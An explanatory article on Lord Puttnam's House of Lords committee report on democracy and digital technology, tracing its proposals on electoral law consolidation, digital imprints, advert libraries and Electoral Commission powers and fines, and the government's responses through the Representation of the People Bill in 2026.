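# Lord Puttnam's committee on electoral law, online political advertising and misinformation

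## The committee and the electoral law it wanted rewritten

*Digital Technology and the Resurrection of Trust* is a report on the internet's effect on British democracy, published by the House of Lords Democracy and Digital Technologies Committee on 29 June 2020. Many of its 45 recommendations deal with elections and false information. The committee called for public databases of online adverts, a code against inaccurate campaign advertising, and a statement on online political material of who is behind it. It also wanted the Electoral Commission, the independent body that regulates party and campaign finance, to have more powers and be able to impose larger fines, and companies such as Facebook and Google to have legal duties to limit the spread of misinformation. The committee thought the government should rewrite all of British electoral law rather than add these measures to the existing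 statutes.

Lord Puttnam, who chaired the committee, is a film producer best known for *Chariots of Fire*. He entered the Lords as a Labour peer in 1997, spent much of his time there on media law, and helped shape the Communications Act 2003, under which Ofcom regulates British broadcasting.

### An interrupted inquiry

The Lords appointed the committee on 13 June 2019 with the remit "to consider democracy and digital technologies". Its thirteen members came from the Conservative, Labour, Liberal Democrat and crossbench (independent) benches. They included Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher who chairs the children's digital rights group 5Rights, and Lord Lipsey, a Labour peer who later spoke for the report in Puttnam's place. Kate Dommett, a political scientist at the University of Sheffield, was the committee's specialist adviser.

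Politics and then the pandemic interrupted the committee's work. The government suspended Parliament on 10 September 2019, and peers returned only after the Supreme Court declared the suspension void two weeks later. An early general election followed. *Lord Puttnam makes intervention in Early Parliamentary General Election Bill Debate* records that, in the debate on the bill to hold it, Puttnam asked the minister how ready the country was for a free and fair ballot when its election laws had failed to keep pace with technology. The committee ceased to exist when Parliament was dissolved on 6 November, and the Lords had to set it up again in January 2020. Two months later the pandemic sent the members home. They questioned ministers and agreed their text by video link, and needed their deadline extended from 31 March to 23 June. By then they had received 83 written submissions and heard 66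 witnesses. All the members put their names to the report, which Henson, in *Lord Puttnam*, measured at 153 pages and 77,000 words.

The committee invited the Conservatives, Labour and the Liberal Democrats to a session on 25 February 2020 about how they used digital technology in their campaigns. The Conservatives refused and offered written answers. Labour agreed to send someone but pulled out the day before, so the committee cancelled the session, although the Liberal Democrats had been willing to attend. The parties then answered in writing. In their report, the members said they were disappointed. Puttnam was blunter with ministers on 12 May. According to the House of Lords Democracy and Digital Technologies Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2020), he told them that the whole committee was "appalled" and that some of the written evidence from the two larger parties had proved "downright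 untrue". He gave no example in that exchange. Chloe Smith, the Cabinet Office minister in charge of elections policy, replied that this was the first she had heard of the invitation. The two parties' absence was awkward for a committee seeking legal reform, since any new electoral law would need the votes of at least one of them.

### The law as it stood in 2020

Two statutes contained most of the rules for a British election campaign. The Representation of the People Act 1983 covered the running of elections and individual candidates' spending. The Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000, or PPERA, covered the registration of parties, their donations and their national campaign spending. Parliament passed PPERA before Facebook existed. Much of the 1983 Act comes from the Corrupt and Illegal Practices Act 1883, which was passed when the secret ballot was eleven years old, no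 woman could vote for an MP, and rioting still disrupted polls.

PPERA defines campaign spending separately for parties, for non-party campaigners (people or groups who campaign without standing candidates) and for referendum campaigners, and the 1983 Act has another definition for candidates. Neither Act contains a general definition of a campaigner, so the committee wrote its own. It covers parties, candidates and outside groups, registered or not, whose coordinated activity promotes success in an election or a particular referendum result.

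Responsibility for enforcement is just as divided. The Electoral Commission oversees the money that parties and non-party campaigners raise and spend, but if it spots an inaccuracy in a candidate's spending return, it can take no further action and the police have to deal with the allegation. The Information Commissioner's Office handles campaigners' use of personal data. Under devolution, the Scottish and Welsh parliaments make rules for their own parliamentary and local elections, while Westminster still controls party registration and donations.

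Online advertising makes it especially hard to maintain the distinction between national spending, which promotes a party, and candidate spending, which promotes a named person in one constituency. Each has its own limit, and the national limit is far higher. An advert's content determines which limit applies, regardless of who sees it. Suppose a party pays Facebook to show an advert only to voters in one marginal seat. The cost counts towards the local candidate's limit if the advert praises that candidate, but it counts as national spending if the advert sets out the party's policy on hospitals. Louise Edwards, the Electoral Commission's director of regulation, confirmed to the committee that the rule worked this way. A rich party can therefore concentrate national spending on the few seats likely to decide an election while its candidates still file lawful spending returns.

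Witnesses disagreed about how much this mattered. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, thought targeting had made the separate limits largely cosmetic. A commission at the London School of Economics argued that targeting damaged the level playing field between local candidates. Edwards said there was no evidence that the distinction was failing. The Electoral Commission had fined a party heavily for reporting candidate spending as party spending at the 2015 election, but she regarded that case as an anomaly. She seems to have been answering the narrower question of whether parties obey the rule. They may well do so, but the critics' complaint was that a party can obey it and still outspend its rivals in a single seat.

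### The demand for a single new law

In March 2020 the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, finished a nine-year study of electoral law with its Scottish counterpart. The Law Commission's announcement of the final report, *Electoral reforms would reduce confusion and bring elections into the 21st Century*, describes the laws as "out-dated, confusing and no longer fit for purpose". The commissioners recommended rationalising them into one consistent legal framework for all elections and referendums, with the devolved parliaments keeping their existing powers.

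Their case was largely practical. Each time Parliament creates a new kind of election, as it did with the combined authority mayors first elected in 2017, someone has to write a new set of rules for it. Any later reform meant for all elections then has to be made to each set separately. Under a single framework, Parliament could make most changes once, and so respond faster to new technology. The faster response mattered most to Puttnam's committee, which had repeatedly heard that the law was not keeping up with digital campaigning. The Electoral Commission had also told the committee that wholesale reform would be its main request to the government.

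The committee accordingly asked ministers for a bill, based on the Law Commission's proposals, "that comprehensively modernises electoral law", and wanted it through all its stages before the next general election. But the Law Commission had left national spending out of its review because it thought the subject too political for a neutral body, though it said any complete reform ought to cover it. A bill based only on its proposals would have tidied up the rules for conducting elections but barely changed those on national campaign money. The committee's digital proposals would also have had to be added separately.

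Smith had already told the committee in May that she would not start by consolidating the law, which was "not necessarily my priority". The committee's report dropped the qualification and said that it was not her priority. She granted that the law was complex and that some of it was Victorian. But she pointed out that millions of people voted in elections whose results nobody doubted, and she refused to call the system a failure. Her programme also had to cover the practical running of elections, their security, and fraud. The committee replied that these aims did not compete with making the statute clearer, which would help achieve them.

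Baroness Morris of Yardley, a Labour member and former education secretary, told the minister, Smith, that by the time the government found room for a bill, the problem would have changed and Parliament would be solving the one from two years before. Smith replied that the law should be based on principles. If it guaranteed voters certain information on any app or device, it could survive changes in technology. This was a fair answer about drafting, but Morris had asked about the wait for parliamentary time. On that, Smith could offer only sympathy, since an election and then a pandemic had disrupted the legislative programme.

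### From the government's reply to the Elections Act

The first official reaction came on 16 July 2020, when a minister told the Lords how much the department welcomed the report, according to Hansard's *Digital Platforms* (2020). UK Parliament's *Democracy and Digital Technologies*, the list of the inquiry's publications, dates the formal response to 1 September. The committee had ceased to exist on publishing its report, as UK Parliament's official page, *Democracy and Digital Technologies Committee*, notes, so its members could press ministers only as individual peers.

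In a lecture on 15 October 2021, Puttnam said "lamentable" was the only accurate word for the government's response (Puttnam, 2021, *Lord Puttnam announces retirement from House of Lords*). He said ministers had made little attempt to deal with the evidence or improve on the committee's better suggestions, and that the text read "as if written by a robot". He also attacked the government's Elections Bill, then going through Parliament, which he thought would undermine the Electoral Commission's independence. The response was one of several reasons he gave for leaving the Lords that month. He was eighty, an age he had once recommended as a limit for peers, and the Brexit debates had exhausted his patience with ministers.

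The Lords did not debate the report until 11 March 2022, some twenty months after publication. Puttnam watched from the steps of the Throne because he could no longer speak in the chamber, and Lipsey opened the debate in his place. Lipsey contrasted the committee's high ambitions with the government's low ones (Hansard, 2022). He acknowledged that ministers had made progress on labelling online adverts and on digital literacy. But the comprehensive bill, the committee's central request, remained "in the long grass", he said, and ministers had put what he called a partisan Elections Bill ahead of the Law Commission's work. He added that when the committee asked for fuller declarations of election spending, the government answered that it must not overburden campaigners. Lord Mitchell, another committee member, guessed that a junior official had written the government's response under orders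 to fill 25 pages and say nothing.

These complaints about the report's reception came from people who had helped write it, and most of those who spoke against the response sat on the opposition benches. Still, the minister replying for the government, Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, did not defend the timetable and conceded that the debate had been "too long in coming" (Hansard, *Digital Technology (Democracy and Digital Technologies Committee Report)*, 2022). Lipsey claimed some success outside electoral law, above all the joint parliamentary committee that had examined the draft Online Safety Bill.

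The Elections Bill became the Elections Act 2022 in April of that year. Among other changes, it introduced photo identification at polling stations and a labelling rule for online campaign material, but it amended the existing statutes rather than replacing them. In October 2022 a committee of MPs asked the government to begin work on a long-term strategy for rationalising electoral law before the next general election. This was a more modest request than that of Puttnam's committee, which had asked for a finished Act by then. UK Parliament's *Government response to Electoral Commission report published* records that the government accepted none of the recommendations the MPs addressed to it. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Government dismisses call from MPs to start work*, ministers explained that the 2022 Act dealt with more immediate dangers, such as the electoral fraud seen in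 Tower Hamlets in 2014, and that their first task was to put it into effect.

### After the 2024 election

The committee's deadline passed on 4 July 2024, when the country voted under the old framework and Labour took office. MPs then asked for consolidation again, warning that the "fabric may not hold" at future elections, a phrase that Local Government Lawyer's *MPs call for consolidation of electoral law* carried in its headline. The new ministers talked about trust more readily than their predecessors had. The UK Government's *Government response to EC report on 2024 polls* called Britain's democratic institutions strong but described a "crisis of confidence" in politics. The title of the UK Government's July 2025 elections strategy, *Restoring trust in our democracy*, was close to the one Puttnam had first planned for his report. He had changed "restoration" to "resurrection" in the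 final draft because he found the evidence so damning.

The strategy led to the Representation of the People Bill, which had 91 clauses and 17 schedules as it stood in the Lords. Its best-known provision lowers the voting age for the House of Commons to 16. It is not the consolidating law that the Law Commission designed, and changes to it still work by amending older Acts. A new clause before MPs on 2 September 2026, printed in Hansard's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026), would stop parties accepting donations in cryptocurrency. It would add words to section 52 of PPERA, a new subsection to section 55, and a new section 55A. Peers have also proposed changes to existing law. Amendments in UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill*, the list for the Lords committee stage, refer to the voting rules of the 1983 Act "as amended by this Act".

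The Bill had its second reading in the Lords on 14 September 2026. Nearly fifty peers spoke over more than five hours, according to *The Representation of the People Bill reaches the Lords* by Harrison (2026), who runs a campaign for proportional representation. The committee stage was still under way in late November. Peers debated British voters abroad on 24 November (BOVF, *Overseas voting debated in the House of Lords*) but had yet to reach some other amendments, including one proposing a review of voting systems (UK Parliament, *Lord Pack's amendment, After Clause 84*). After committee, the Bill still needs its report stage and third reading in the Lords, and the Commons must agree to any changes. Even if it passes, British elections will still run under the 1983 Act and PPERA, both of which are longer and more heavily amended than when the Law Commission called for a single framework.

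## Imprints and public databases of online political adverts

British election leaflets must carry an imprint, which states who is responsible for them. PPERA required imprints on printed campaign material but not on digital material. At the 2019 general election, a group that used the same words and picture in a leaflet and a Facebook advert had to show who was behind them only on the leaflet.

The Electoral Commission had been asking for digital imprints since 2003. It advised campaigners to add them voluntarily in the meantime, but Puttnam's committee found it unclear how widely they did so. By 2020, hardly anyone opposed the idea. The Royal Statistical Society counted eight recommendations for imprints from other committees and inquiries in two years. Even the Conservative Party, which had refused to appear before Puttnam's committee, wrote in support, arguing that imprints would let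 the public hold publishers to account for inappropriate content.

The government agreed too. Ministers consulted on digital imprints in late 2018 and promised in May 2019 to produce a technical proposal by the end of that year. But no proposal appeared, and the December election went ahead under the old rules. In April 2020 the government told the peers that it would announce details "in due course". It used the same phrase a few weeks later in its reply to MPs on the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, printed in the committee's *Electoral law* (2020). Puttnam's committee called the delay "unacceptable".

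Scotland had already shown that requiring imprints on digital material could work. Campaigners in the 2014 independence referendum had to include them, and the Scottish Parliament put a similar requirement in the referendums law it passed in December 2019. Westminster ministers could extend the imprint rules without a new Act. PPERA let the Secretary of State apply its rules to non-printed material by regulations, which do not have to go through all the stages of a bill, and ministers could extend the rules in other electoral statutes in much the same way. The committee asked them to legislate immediately and suggested these regulations as a stopgap until Parliament rewrote electoral law as a whole.

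Ministers took the slower route of putting digital imprint rules in the Elections Act 2022. The rules took effect on 1 November 2023, more than three years after the committee's report. According to the Electoral Commission's *New law shows voters who is behind political ads*, they also cover Welsh elections because the Senedd consented, while Scotland had introduced its own rules for devolved elections in 2020.

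### How the imprint rules work

Under the basic duty in section 41 of the *Elections Act 2022*, nobody may publish material covered by the rules unless the imprint forms part of it or, where that is "not reasonably practicable", appears as text somewhere directly accessible from it. The Electoral Commission's *Draft statutory guidance on digital imprints* (2023) explains how to apply this. Digital material can be text, images, speech or music, so the rules can cover podcast adverts and electronic billboards. They can also cover WhatsApp messages, but not phone calls or SMS texts. The material must be available to the public or a section of it, which excludes a party's email to its own members. The rules also apply to material published from abroad if people in the United Kingdom can see it.

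The imprint rules depend largely on whether someone has paid the platform to show the material as an advert. Anyone who pays, including a private individual, must add an imprint if the advert's sole or main purpose is to influence support for a party, candidate, elected office-holder or referendum result. This duty applies all year round. Regulations extending the old print rules would probably have covered only election material, so the slower route had some benefit.

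The purpose test excludes much political advertising. In the guidance's example, an organisation that wants to bring back the death penalty needs an imprint on an advert criticising a party that opposes the death penalty, and on one calling for a referendum. It does not need one on an advert that only predicts that executions would have good results, because the purpose of that advert is to win support for a policy. A group that worded its adverts carefully could therefore advertise heavily on an issue that voters associate with one party without ever having to identify itself.

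The guidance calls all other material "organic", meaning that nobody has paid a platform to show it as an advert. Organic material needs an imprint only if it both relates to an election, a major referendum or a petition to recall an MP, and comes from a registered party, a candidate, an elected office-holder or a registered campaigner. A member of the public doesn't need an imprint to post a meme attacking a party, but a campaigner who pays Facebook to boost that meme must add one.

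When a party pays an influencer, rather than a platform, to have praise for it posted on the influencer's own channel, the post counts as organic. It still needs an imprint during an election campaign, because the influencer is publishing on behalf of a party. On a plain reading of the rules, the same influencer's post for an unregistered group would not need an imprint, since neither the group nor the influencer is on the list of those whose organic posts require one.

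An imprint gives the name and postal address of the promoter (whoever caused the material to be published) and of anyone for whom the promoter is acting. The address can be a PO box. The imprint must be legible on any device, and campaigners can move it out of the advert only because of the platform's technical limits, not because it spoils the design. On Twitter in 2023, the character limit often justified putting the imprint in the user's profile, one click away. TikTok allowed only 80 characters in a profile, so the Commission advised putting the imprint in the video.

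People who share a post unaltered can rely on its original imprint. A registered campaigner who crops the imprint out of a party's image and reposts the image without a new imprint commits an offence. Party broadcasts are exempt, and so is material on a website devoted to journalism, unless it is an advert.

Enforcement follows the awkward division that already existed for campaign spending. The police deal with material about a particular candidate or office-holder, and the Electoral Commission deals with material about parties or groups of candidates. Both act only when they consider it proportionate and in the public interest, taking account of factors such as intent and how many people saw the material.

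### Compliance since 2024

The 2024 general election was the first under these rules. Kate Dommett, a former specialist adviser to the committee, and two colleagues studied compliance, and the Electoral Reform Society's *Briefing on Imprints* (2026) gives their results. Of the material that needed an imprint, 68.9 per cent had one in some form, but only 5.7 per cent met all the Commission's requirements. About half of the imprints were a click away instead of in the material itself. The researchers could not count 37.7 per cent of the imprints as legible, mostly because the text was tiny.

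The 5.7 per cent figure may exaggerate the amount of lawbreaking, since the Act allows an imprint one click away when a platform leaves no room for it. But that exception does not excuse imprints in tiny text, and nearly a third of the material had no imprint of any kind.

Before the law changed, just 29 per cent of people thought they could discover who was behind political content online, according to an Electoral Commission survey on the 2019 election cited by the House of Lords Democracy and Digital Technologies Committee. Repeating that question would be the obvious way to test the new law. The fact-checking charity Full Fact, in a briefing on the government's plans for an elections bill, cited the Commission's 2024 finding that 76 per cent thought not enough was being done about false information in elections, but that figure does not show whether people can identify an advert's publisher.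 The compliance study is more useful, and it gives little reason to expect that the 29 per cent has risen far.

The Commission fined Reform UK in October 2026 for breaking the imprint rules. Herbert (2026) reports in *Reform UK handed fine after breaking electoral law* that three of the party's accounts, on X, Instagram and LinkedIn, had no imprints between at least November 2025 and January 2026. The party had also run an advert without an imprint in the *Telegraph* in February 2026, promoting the politician Robert Jenrick. The Commission found that the advert's purpose was to promote the party and its candidates in the May elections, although its focus on one politician might have made it look like a matter for the police. It set the fine at £1,750 and raised it to £2,187.50 when Reform missed the payment deadline. Reform has since paid. Spotlight on Corruption's *Credible Deterrence* (2026)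 found that the number of investigations of all kinds that the Commission concluded fell by 89 per cent between 2019 and 2025.

Material that has an imprint can still mislead readers. Before the Caerphilly by-election in October 2025, Reform sent a letter that looked handwritten and came from an elderly neighbour who claimed to be a lifelong Labour voter. According to Barber (2026), in *Reform ordered to pay Electoral Commission fine over imprint rule breaches*, small print at the end identified it as Reform's election material, but local people still called it deceptive. The same can happen online. The Electoral Reform Society cites experiments in which partisan adverts gained an advantage from a non-partisan label, because viewers did not get the usual cue that the adverts came from a party. The advantage was larger over adverts with a party's badge than over adverts with an imprint, so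 a badge seems to make viewers warier than an imprint does.

In its 2025 elections strategy, the government proposed that material from parties and candidates should also name the party. *Imprints* (2026), a UK Government policy paper on the Representation of the People Bill, lists three changes but not this one. The most important would extend the duty on organic material to unregistered campaign groups, though not to individuals, which should also close the gap for hired influencers. The Bill would make the Electoral Commission the main enforcer of all imprint rules, while letting it refer cases to the police. It would also allow small corrections to the guidance, such as a platform's new name, without the approval of ministers and Parliament. Scotland again acted first, with a 2025 Act that already requires unregistered groups to put imprints on organic material at Scottish elections.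 The Electoral Commission enforces this, according to guidance on the Scottish Parliament's website.

### Advert libraries

A voter cannot learn from an imprint how much the campaigner spent, whom the advert was aimed at, or what the campaigner is showing to other people. Who Targets Me's *Digital 'Imprints’ are coming to the UK* made this objection before the rules took effect, and argued that future laws should open up data on targeting, spending and reach. An advert library, a searchable public database of the adverts on a platform, can provide this data.

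Facebook and Google already ran advert libraries voluntarily in 2019, and the general election that year exposed their weaknesses. Google's figures showed Labour spending £50 on adverts in the week the election was called and nothing the week after, although Labour was spending tens of thousands of pounds on Google Search. Google blamed human error, but the committee complained that the company had been reluctant to correct the figures during the campaign and had not explained how it checked them. Less than 48 hours before polling day, tens of thousands of political adverts disappeared from Facebook's archive. Some libraries also gave spending only in wide bands, which made it hard for the Electoral Commission to work out what a campaign had spent.

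The committee measured the libraries against five standards from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. Mozilla wanted an archive to include party political adverts, adverts about issues and unpaid posts by well-known political publishers. For each advert, it should show the price, the audience the advertiser chose and the audience reached. Researchers should be able to search the archive and download it in bulk. New adverts should appear within 24 hours and remain available for ten years, and anyone should be free to use and share the data. Jon Lloyd of Mozilla told the committee that Google's archive met four of the standards, although it had no information on targeting criteria or on how users responded to adverts. He said that Facebook's archive met two and did not work at all much of the time.

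Mozilla also suggested including every advert on a platform, whatever its subject. The committee adopted this because a library of political adverts depends on someone deciding which adverts are political. If the platform decides, it can make mistakes, and an advertiser who wants to stay hidden can try to evade the definition. If the database includes every advert, researchers can make their own selection. It would also be far larger and contain almost entirely commercial adverts, which is presumably why the committee cared so much about search tools.

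The committee wanted Ofcom in charge. The Electoral Commission mainly regulates parties' money, whereas Ofcom regulates content and was expected to regulate the platforms. The Electoral Commission had itself suggested using the Online Harms regime to set common standards. Under the committee's plan, Ofcom would issue a code of practice, and a platform could meet its duty of care only by keeping a "comprehensive, real time and publicly accessible database of all adverts".

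Chloe Smith, the minister for elections policy, told the committee that the companies had shown they could provide transparency themselves, and she was not persuaded that the Electoral Commission needed more powers in this area. The committee thought this "at best naïve, and at worst complacent". It had a good case after the Google and Facebook failures, since nobody outside the companies had the authority to make them fix their records.

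Advert libraries are still voluntary. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the government on ethics, called for compulsory ones in 2021. The Electoral Reform Society was still calling for them in February 2026, complaining that the information varied in accuracy and that some platforms provided none.

### The European law and the platforms' response

The European Union did legislate, and its Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising requires a label on each political advert and a notice with details such as who paid and how much. It also sets up a public repository for online political adverts and restricts the use of personal data to target them. These rules are close to what British campaigners want, though they cover only political adverts.

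In response, Google and Meta, which owns Facebook, had both stopped accepting political adverts in the EU by October 2025, citing legal uncertainty and the difficulty of complying. Full Fact notes that some large companies did the same in Canada when the law there required them to publish details of adverts. A repository is much less useful if two of the largest sellers of online advertising have no political adverts to include. Campaigners also lose a cheap way of reaching voters, which may affect smaller campaigners most.

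The committee's design might have kept platforms from refusing political adverts. A platform that must publish all its adverts has to build the database anyway, so it saves little by refusing the political ones. Full Fact wants a library of political adverts only, so to keep platforms from refusing them, it proposes that platforms should have to comply with the transparency rules before they can sell any commercial advertising in the United Kingdom. Ofcom would build the library, and platforms would have to supply each advert's details within 72 hours. The adverts would later go to the National Archives, since the EU repository keeps them for only seven years.

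A few peers want to ban many of these adverts instead. Amendment 223 to the Representation of the People Bill (UK Parliament, *Lord Doyle's amendment, After Clause 73*) would extend the British ban on political advertising on television and radio to online video and audio services. Lord Doyle, who sits without a party, tabled it with the support of a Labour and a Conservative peer, and gave YouTube and smart speakers as examples. Ofcom would enforce the ban. The wording covers any internet service that gives users access to video or audio content, so it could be read to include Facebook and Instagram. Unpaid political videos would remain legal. The Lords had not considered the amendment by 24 November 2026.

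### A light register for small campaigners

Imprints and advert libraries are of little use to voters if the name on the advert means nothing to them. The Open Rights Group warned the committee about "astroturf" campaigns, which pose as grassroots movements while a lobbying company or an existing political campaign pays for them. In 2020 most groups had to register as non-party campaigners only if they spent more than £20,000 in England, or £10,000 in Scotland. Those that spent less could keep their backers secret.

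The simplest remedy would have been to lower the threshold, but the Electoral Commission objected that this would burden small groups and take up a lot of its own resources. Two academics, Luke Temple and Ana Langer, had a similar worry about transparency rules in general, because small civil society organisations lack the lawyers and accountants to deal with them. They wanted free, properly funded advice to accompany any new rules. The example of the United States supported the case for a lower threshold. Campaigners there register with the Federal Election Commission, and the imprint on a Facebook advert can link directly to the register.

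As a compromise, the committee asked the Electoral Commission to study whether groups below the threshold could join a second, lighter register. They would name their trustees or legally responsible people and their five largest funders, but would not have to declare their spending. The entries could add detail to online imprints. If the scheme proved feasible, the government would consider including it in the new electoral law.

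This answers much of the objection about paperwork. But the proposal had no minimum, so a residents' group that spent £50 on adverts might have had to publish the names of its donors, which would surely have put some of them off. The committee also hoped the register would reassure people about automated donations, in which software sends many small sums. It is hard to see how it would, because someone who split a large gift into hundreds of payments under different names would not appear among the five largest funders.

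Suppose an unregistered group spends £5,000 on Facebook adverts urging people to vote against the governing party at a general election. That is too little to require full registration, either in 2020 or now. What a curious voter could find out would vary a good deal:

| The voter's question | In 2020 | Under the committee's plan | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who placed the advert? | Whatever Facebook's own label showed | Name and address in the imprint | Name and address in the imprint |
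| Who runs the group? | No official record | Trustees or responsible people, on the register | No official record |
| Who funds it? | No official record | The five largest funders, on the register | No official record |
| How much did the adverts cost? | A range, if Facebook's library was working | The amount paid, in the library | Whatever Facebook chooses to publish |
| Whom did the group target? | Whatever Facebook chose to publish | The audience chosen and the audience reached | Whatever Facebook chooses to publish |

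The imprint in the last column may contain only an unfamiliar name and a PO box. The group does not have to name its donors, because under the Commission's guidance a gift towards general running costs does not mean that the group publishes on the donor's behalf. If the Bill passes, the group's unpaid election posts will also need an imprint, with the same name and PO box.

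## The Electoral Commission's powers and fines

A platform that sells a political advert usually knows more about the buyer than the imprint shows. In 2020 the Electoral Commission could make a platform hand over that information only after opening a formal investigation into a suspected breach of electoral law. Louise Edwards of the Commission told Lord Puttnam's committee that the law, rather than a lack of resources, was the obstacle. Her colleague Craig Westwood stressed the need for speed, because some people vote by post before a campaign ends.

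### Information from the platforms

In 2018 the Commission asked for the power to demand information from anyone who might hold it, where this was in the public interest, without first opening an investigation. For example, if an unknown group started buying large numbers of Facebook adverts ten days before an election, the Commission could require Facebook to disclose who was paying and how much. If the group had spent enough to have to register, the Commission could tell it so before polling day. If not, the Commission could drop the matter without treating the group as a suspect.

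The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, already had a power of this kind. The House of Lords Democracy and Digital Technologies Committee supported the Electoral Commission's request but did not want to give it all the ICO's powers. The ICO can also issue assessment notices, to check an organisation's practices, and enforcement notices, to order changes. The committee had seen no evidence that the Electoral Commission needed either.

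The Committee on Standards in Public Life made the same recommendation in 2021. Chloe Smith, still the minister responsible, replied for the UK Government in *Government response to 'Regulating Election Finance'* (2021). She pointed out that the Commission could already question registered campaigners at any time, and others, such as suppliers, during an investigation. She warned that extending its powers might have a "chilling effect" on campaigning. That is a reasonable worry when volunteers get letters from a regulator, but a letter to Facebook would hardly deter them from campaigning.

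Ministers made a partial concession in the Elections Act 2022. According to Hansard, Lord Parkinson told peers that the new imprint regime included a general duty on any person or organisation to share information that the Commission requested. This still left a gap in the Commission's powers outside the imprint rules. Philip Rycroft later reviewed foreign interference in politics for the government. According to the UK Government's *The Rycroft Review HM Government Response*, ministers wanted him to test whether the government's defences were strong enough. He found "gaps and inadequacies" in the Commission's enforcement powers and singled out its limited powers to gather information.

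Baroness Hodge of Barking, a Labour peer, has proposed a remedy in Amendment 233 to the Representation of the People Bill. Jeffrey (2026), in *Why won't Labour give the Electoral Commission some teeth?*, explains that this would let the Commission obtain any information it needed before a formal investigation, not just information on income and expenditure. A separate clause already in the Bill would let the Commission share information with other regulators and the police. That should help with cases that involve more than one of these bodies, but it would not require a platform to name an advertiser.

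### Receipts for digital spending

Campaigners report their national spending under broad headings such as "advertising", with no separate category for digital campaigning. If a party pays an agency £300,000 for adverts, its return may not show how much went on billboards and how much on Facebook, or which towns saw the adverts. John Brace, who regularly inspects candidates' returns in his area, told the committee that these also did not always show the true cost of digital campaigning.

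The Commission wanted more detailed receipts from digital suppliers and a finer breakdown of spending. Puttnam's committee agreed that the law should require detailed returns, although it formally recommended that the Commission write statutory guidance on how much detail to give. The committee also suggested linking returns to imprints, so that anyone who looked up the name on an advert could find the spending behind it.

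In 2021 the Committee on Standards in Public Life called more specifically for invoices for targeted adverts to show the messages used, the parts of the country targeted and the cost of each campaign. A reader of the £300,000 return might then see that the party had spent £40,000 of it showing one advert in three marginal seats.

Smith objected that the law already covered advertising in every medium, and that a list of categories could go out of date and accidentally leave some spending out. A category for "other" spending would deal with most of that. Her second objection, that suppliers decide what to put on an invoice, was harder to answer. A party could be in breach because an agency or a platform had not given enough detail. The largest parties could presumably insist on that detail as a condition of payment, but a small campaigner buying adverts through Facebook's website could not.

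MPs asked again in 2022 for a separate digital category in spending returns, and the government refused, according to UK Parliament. Labour ministers have not taken up the idea either. The digital campaigning section of their 2025 elections strategy covers only imprints.

### Candidates' spending

Some witnesses worried about parties aiming national spending at marginal seats. Bethany Shiner, a legal academic at Middlesex University, urged the committee to strengthen the rules against this. Luke Temple and Ana Langer expected greater transparency to force a rethink of the separate limits on party and candidate spending. Edwards saw no evidence that the distinction was failing. But the Commission had long wanted to oversee candidates' spending, because a single regulator could compare their returns with the party's.

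Candidates send their returns to the local returning officer, who passes them to the Electoral Commission for publication, according to WiredGov's *General election candidate spending and donation data published*. But in 2020 only the police could act on a false return. The committee wanted the Commission to oversee candidates and review which types of spending belonged under each limit. One practical difficulty, which the Law Commission had pointed out, was that the Electoral Commission had no register of candidates and so could not tell who had failed to file a return.

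In 2021 the government refused, arguing that offences by candidates were local and best left to the police. In the 2022 Act, ministers focused on reassuring candidates that they would not be liable for help in kind they had neither used nor known about.

The UK Government's 2025 strategy reversed this position. Ministers now accepted that candidates' offences often went unpunished because prosecution seemed disproportionate, while candidates and their agents had to worry about a police investigation over a minor mistake. The Bill would therefore allow the Commission to fine candidates, local campaigners and people campaigning over petitions to recall an MP. It would also make most administrative offences, such as filing a return late, a civil matter. Prosecutors could still pursue the most serious cases, in which someone had deliberately or recklessly evaded the rules.

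An amendment from Lord Pack would give the Commission quicker access to candidates' contact details, which should ease the difficulty the Law Commission identified. The other half of the committee's recommendation, a review of which spending counts towards which limit, has made less progress. Ministers did not offer such a review in the strategy's enforcement proposals or in their March 2026 summary of the Bill.

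### The maximum fine

Since 2010 the Commission has been able to fine campaigners up to £20,000 for an offence, or up to £5,000 for some types. Many of its fines in 2020 were between £200 and £600, often because local volunteers had misreported a donation. The case for a higher maximum was based on serious offences by rich campaigns. In the Committee on Standards in Public Life's *improvements are needed to ensure transparency for voters in a digital age* (2018), the Commission had warned that parties might treat fines as "the cost of doing business".

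Puttnam's committee recommended a maximum fine of £500,000 or 4 per cent of a campaign's total spending, whichever was greater. Both figures have precedents in data protection law. The Information Commissioner's Office could impose fines of up to £500,000 under the Data Protection Act 1998, and by 2020 its maximum was €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher.

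The table applies the committee's formula to the three parties whose 2017 spending it cited, and to Labour, the largest spender in 2024. The last column gives the limit ministers now plan.

| Campaign | Spending | 4 per cent of spending | Maximum fine under the committee's formula | Maximum fine the government plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives, 2017 | £18.5 million | £740,000 | £740,000 | £500,000 |
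| Labour, 2017 | £11 million | £440,000 | £500,000 | £500,000 |
| Liberal Democrats, 2017 | £6.8 million | £272,000 | £500,000 | £500,000 |
| Labour, 2024 | About £30 million | About £1.2 million | About £1.2 million | £500,000 |

Four per cent of a campaign's spending exceeds £500,000 only when the campaign spends over £12.5 million, so in 2017 the percentage would have mattered only for the Conservatives. The formula was potentially much harsher on small parties, because one that spent £50,000 on its campaign could in theory have been fined ten times that amount. The committee relied on the Commission to keep fines proportionate to the offence.

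The Committee on Standards in Public Life supported the formula in 2021, in a passage that a peer read out during the *Elections Bill Debate* (Hansard, 2022). The public also seemed to favour higher fines. In Commission polling from early 2020, also quoted in Hansard, 52 per cent thought a £20,000 maximum was too low and 27 per cent thought it was about right. One peer proposed only a modest increase to make up for inflation.

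Viscount Younger of Leckie, replying for the government, rejected even that (Hansard, *All 1 Viscount Younger of Leckie contributions to the Elections Act 2022*, 2022). He noted that the £20,000 limit applied to each offence, and that the courts could impose unlimited fines for some crimes. He thought the comparison with the ICO was unfair because political parties are not global corporations. More than 350 were registered, many run mostly by volunteers, and the threat of large fines might put people off taking part. He also took a Labour peer's remark that the Commission had not used the maximum lately as a sign that raising it was not urgent.

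The point about volunteers was a good argument against a £500,000 maximum for every party, but it did little to justify a £20,000 maximum for a party spending £18.5 million. MPs on the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee recommended the Puttnam committee's formula again later in 2022, and ministers again refused. WiredGov's *Concerns over timetable for electoral law changes* reports that the Commission supported the MPs' £500,000 figure but not their proposed 12-month limit on its investigations.

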